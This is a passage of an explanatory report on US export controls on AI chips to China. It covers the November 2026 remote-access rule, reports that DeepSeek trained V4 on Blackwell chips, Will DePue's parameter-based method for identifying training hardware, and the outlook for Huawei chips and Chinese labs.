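Chinese companies could also use advanced chips without importing them, by renting computing power abroad. The October 2023 rule required a license to export such chips to any country "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not say whether this covered renting out computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that computing services were outside the export rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Data centers for Chinese customers multiplied in Southeast Asia. Malaysia alone imported about 275,000 Nvidia AI chips in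 2024 and 2025, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Fernholz cites.

A new rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, is meant to end this. Suppliers now need a license if they know that their chips will go to a foreign data center that gives Chinese companies access to a large amount of computing power. The threshold is a total score of 12 million, obtained by adding up the scores of all the chips those companies can use. Data centers that are linked to each other count as one. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) converts the threshold into hardware:

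| Hardware | Score per unit | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 (Blackwell) | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack with 72 B200s (GB200 system) | 2,592,000 | 5 |

The 2,048 H800s that trained V3 have a total score of about 32 million, so a Chinese company would now have trouble renting even a cluster of that size. Suppliers must ask a data center who its customers are and who owns them. If the data center won't answer, the supplier must assume a license is required. Data centers that already rent more than the permitted amount to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a license, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The rule also applies when someone else uses the chips to train a model for a Chinese company.

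The rule does not cover data centers in the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. The bureau will review applications case by case, without a presumption of denial. The legal authority for the rule is also uncertain. WilmerHale points out that the bureau had supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation.

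The bureau also claims that the 2023 rule already covered some of this business, namely data centers whose main users are Chinese companies. National Law Review expects this to surprise many companies in China and Southeast Asia, which had assumed that renting was legal.

### Reports that DeepSeek used Blackwell chips

Blackwell is the Nvidia chip generation after Hopper, and selling Blackwell chips to China has always required a license. In December 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek had acquired about 2,000 of them. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* added that DeepSeek reportedly needed them for its next model because they have special hardware for sparse attention. Nvidia called such smuggling reports far-fetched, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries far fetched reports of smuggling*.

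On February 23, 2026, a senior Trump administration official said that DeepSeek had trained its upcoming model on Blackwell chips, according to The Straits Times' *China’s DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*. The official said the chips were probably in DeepSeek's data center in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China, and expected DeepSeek to remove technical traces of the American chips before the release. The official did not explain how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. Nvidia declined to comment, and DeepSeek did not respond.

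Nobody outside the government could test the claim until DeepSeek released V4 two months later and published its parameters.

### How a model's parameters can reveal a chip

Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit Unemployment Labs, published his analysis on November 12, 2026. The analysis uses the random numbers a model starts with before training. A program produces these numbers from one number, called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence.

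A GPU divides this job among many threads that run in parallel, and each thread writes its numbers at regular intervals. Kasanmascheff gives DePue's simplified example in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*. With 48 threads, the first thread fills positions 1, 49 and 97. With 40 threads, the same numbers are at positions 1, 41 and 81. Anyone who knows the seed can therefore work out how many threads the GPU used.

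The number of threads depends on the chip. PyTorch, the most common software for developing AI models, uses 2,048 threads for each of the chip's processing units when it fills a large set of parameters. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* gives the number of units for each type:

| Chip | Processing units | Threads |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H800, H200) | 132 | 270,336 |
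| Blackwell, B200 and B300 | 148 | 303,104 |
| Blackwell, GB200 and GB300 systems | 152 | 311,296 |

Training changes most of the starting values, but some survive. For example, a model has a vector for every token in its vocabulary, and the vectors of tokens that never occur in the training text may keep their original numbers. DePue compared these surviving values with about 6 trillion combinations of seeds and thread layouts, then tested the best matches on parameters he had left out of the search.

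### The evidence for V3 and V4

DePue found the same seed in V3 and V4-Flash, the smaller of the two V4 models, and regenerated their starting values on real chips. An H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values that he tested in V3. A B300 reproduced 445 of 469 rows of numbers from V4-Flash exactly and another 16 closely, and training had partly changed the remaining 8, according to *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026). Neither chip could reproduce the other model's values. Since the seed was the same, the difference almost certainly comes from the hardware.

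With so many combinations to try, some would match by chance. DePue calculates that the best chance match should be about 8 standard deviations above random variation. For the six Chinese models in which he found signs of Blackwell chips, the strongest matches were 49 to 1,385 standard deviations above it.

He also applied the method to 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it gave the right answer every time. One was Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra, which the company trained partly on GB200 systems. The method's main weakness is that a developer could create the starting values on one chip and train the model on another. But developers usually disclose the chips they trained on, so given the 24 matches, they probably tend to use the same kind of chip for both.

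An alternative explanation is that DeepSeek used an AMD chip, the MI300X. It has 304 processing units, and DePue confirmed on a real one that it can produce Blackwell's patterns when only 148 or 152 of them are switched on. But AMD and Nvidia chips round some results differently. Among 377 surviving values in V4-Flash for which the two would differ, 363 matched Nvidia and none matched AMD. DePue could not repeat this check for V4-Pro, but DeepSeek would have had no obvious reason to switch off half of every chip in a cluster. The United States also restricts exports of the MI300X.

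The evidence for V4-Pro is also weaker in other ways. DePue matched it to GB200 or GB300 systems only by statistics, without reproducing its values on a real chip. His public files also lacked the data for V4-Pro, according to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026). DePue says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic checked his results, but he does not name them, and both companies compete with DeepSeek. By mid-November, no outside group had repeated all his tests on real chips.

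The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) found no comment in the reports it reviewed from the companies whose models he analyzed. Still, the exact matches for V4-Flash are hard to explain unless DeepSeek had access to at least one Blackwell chip.

The analysis cannot confirm or rule out the older suspicion that DeepSeek secretly trained V3 on H100s, because the H100 and the H800 have the same number of processing units.

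### How many Blackwell chips V4-Pro would have needed

The traces in a model's parameters do not reveal how many chips its developer used, so DePue's estimate of 2,000 to 2,500 for V4-Pro rests on arithmetic. With the B200's peak of 2,250 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and the 35 percent utilization he assumed, a similar calculation gives:

9.7 × 10²⁴ ÷ (2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 3,600) ≈ 3.4 million GPU-hours

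Over 75 days, that would take about 1,900 chips. DePue also applied his method to V3 and got 2,000 to 2,500 chips, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek reported. But V3's chip-hours are public, whereas nobody outside DeepSeek knows how long V4-Pro's training lasted or how fully the chips were used. A Russian news article published a day after the analysis gave his estimate for V4-Pro as 3,000 chips, so he seems to have revised it. According to The Vanguard, he is not confident in these numbers.

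If the estimate is right, V4-Pro was trained on about as many chips as V3. Each B200 does almost 2.3 times as much arithmetic as an H800, which would account for most of the 2.9-fold increase in training compute between the two models. At DePue's price of about $70,000 per chip, the cluster would have cost $140 million to $175 million, roughly three times the cost of V3's.

DeepSeek may not have needed Blackwell chips for this run. On H800s with the same utilization, the run would have taken about 7.8 million GPU-hours. If DeepSeek had the 10,000 H800s that SemiAnalysis estimated and could use all of them, training would have taken about a month. But many of those chips would have been in use for research and serving users, so Blackwell chips would have added capacity.

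The type of chip does not change how many operations V4-Pro's training took, so estimates of its efficiency stay the same. But if DeepSeek trained V4 on Blackwell chips, the model is not an example of a laboratory doing without the best hardware. The export rules would have failed to keep a few thousand of the best chips from DeepSeek, which is a different kind of failure from the one commentators saw in R1.

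### Whether DeepSeek broke the law

DePue says his evidence does not show where the chips were, who owned them or whether anyone violated export controls. If DeepSeek had them in Inner Mongolia, as the American official claimed, somebody almost certainly brought them there illegally. If DeepSeek rented them in Malaysia, most lawyers would have considered this legal when it trained V4, although the Bureau of Industry and Security now disputes that in some cases. V4-Flash and V4-Pro match different types of Blackwell hardware, so DeepSeek may have used more than one cluster, perhaps in different places.

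Both routes were common. The US government says Moonshot AI bought Blackwell systems and rented others abroad, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*. Fernholz reports that Epoch AI estimates about two million advanced chips entered China in 2024 and 2025 through schemes that hid their destination. But access was uneven. The newest models that DePue could read from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all matched Hopper chips.

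Saif Khan, who worked on technology policy in President Joe Biden's White House, sees the reliance on smuggled chips as a sign that China makes far too few of its own. This is plausible, since a company would have little reason to take the legal risk if it could buy enough good chips in China.

### Training on Huawei's chips

Huawei's Ascend chips are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. In 2025 DeepSeek reportedly tried to train a model called R2 on them. The attempts failed repeatedly, according to Tom's Hardware, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training while using Ascend chips for inference. The reports rely on unnamed sources, but they fit DeepSeek's later behavior. Inference is much easier than training because a small group of chips can answer a user's question, while a training run needs thousands of chips to work together for weeks.

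Supply has been another obstacle. In the leaked transcript, which DeepSeek has not confirmed, Liang said he had wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a leading model and had been allotted 16,000. He expected the shortage to last about three years. Huawei planned to make around 750,000 of its latest chips in 2026 for all its customers.

DeepSeek now plans to train its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei's chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, identifies the chip as the Ascend 950 and expects training to take place in 2027. But a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times reported that DeepSeek was already training V5 on Ascend chips. Both accounts could be true if DeepSeek had begun with smaller runs.

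A finished V5 trained mainly on Huawei's chips would be the first good evidence that DeepSeek can train a leading model without Nvidia. So far the plan shows only that DeepSeek considers this possible, or that it has little choice. Other Chinese companies have made similar claims. Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on specialized AI chips, and DePue found no trace of Nvidia hardware in the model. Alibaba's chief executive says the company is training the next generation of Qwen models on chips it designed itself, according to The Korea Times.

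The hardware behind DeepSeek's models, as far as anyone outside the company knows, is as follows:

| Model | Chips | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| V3 and R1 | H800 | DeepSeek's own reports; V3's parameters match a Hopper chip |
| R2 (never released under that name) | Ascend, then Nvidia | Unnamed sources |
| V4-Flash | B200 or B300, at least for the starting values | Exact matches on a real B300 |
| V4-Pro | GB200 or GB300, at least for the starting values | Statistical match |
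| V4.1-Flash | Unknown | DePue found no usable trace |
| V5 | Ascend 950 (planned) | Unnamed sources |

Even if V5 succeeds, Huawei may not be able to make enough chips for many such models, because American controls on chip-making equipment limit its production. According to an Epoch AI analysis cited by the Wall Street Journal, many of Huawei's chips are in a large data center in Inner Mongolia that has about 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2, the largest American data center.

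### What Chinese laboratories expect under the new rule

Computing power was scarce even before the new rule took effect. Since mid-November DeepSeek has limited the length of documents its chatbot accepts, although V4 can handle a million tokens. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that the company wanted to free up chips for training. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba said that research had slowed repeatedly over the past year, partly because of a shortage of computing power.

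Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, and it thinks this interval could grow to twelve months or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A company's newest model is three months old on average if it releases one every six months, and six months old if it releases one every twelve. A twelve-month interval would therefore add three months to Moonshot's average lag, even if each new model were as close to the frontier when released as before.

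Daniel Nishball of SemiAnalysis expects the rule to "close the door to most Chinese lab remote access". Industry insiders told the Wall Street Journal that Chinese companies were looking to rent data centers in the United States and Europe through local firms without obvious links to China. They considered this risky and doubted they could find clusters large enough to train new models. Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, called the combined effect of the chip rule and American measures against distillation a "total lockdown" in the short term.

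People with a stake in the outcome, many of them anonymous, made these forecasts when the rule was only days old. Companies that build products on existing models expect little trouble, because few of them train their own.

The rule's effect on DeepSeek depends on where its Blackwell chips are, which remains unknown. If DeepSeek has been renting them abroad, the data center may have to stop renting them out in early 2027 unless it gets a license. If the chips are in Inner Mongolia, DeepSeek can keep using them but will find it harder to get more. The rule also requires licenses for exports to five countries through which chips had reached China.

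Z.AI, formerly Zhipu, missed its November target for releasing GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. One person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation and said the chip rule could push the release into 2027. Z.AI instead released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, and said a new design made it as good as models three or four times its size. Nobody has independently confirmed this claim. Z.AI still intends to finish GLM-5.5.
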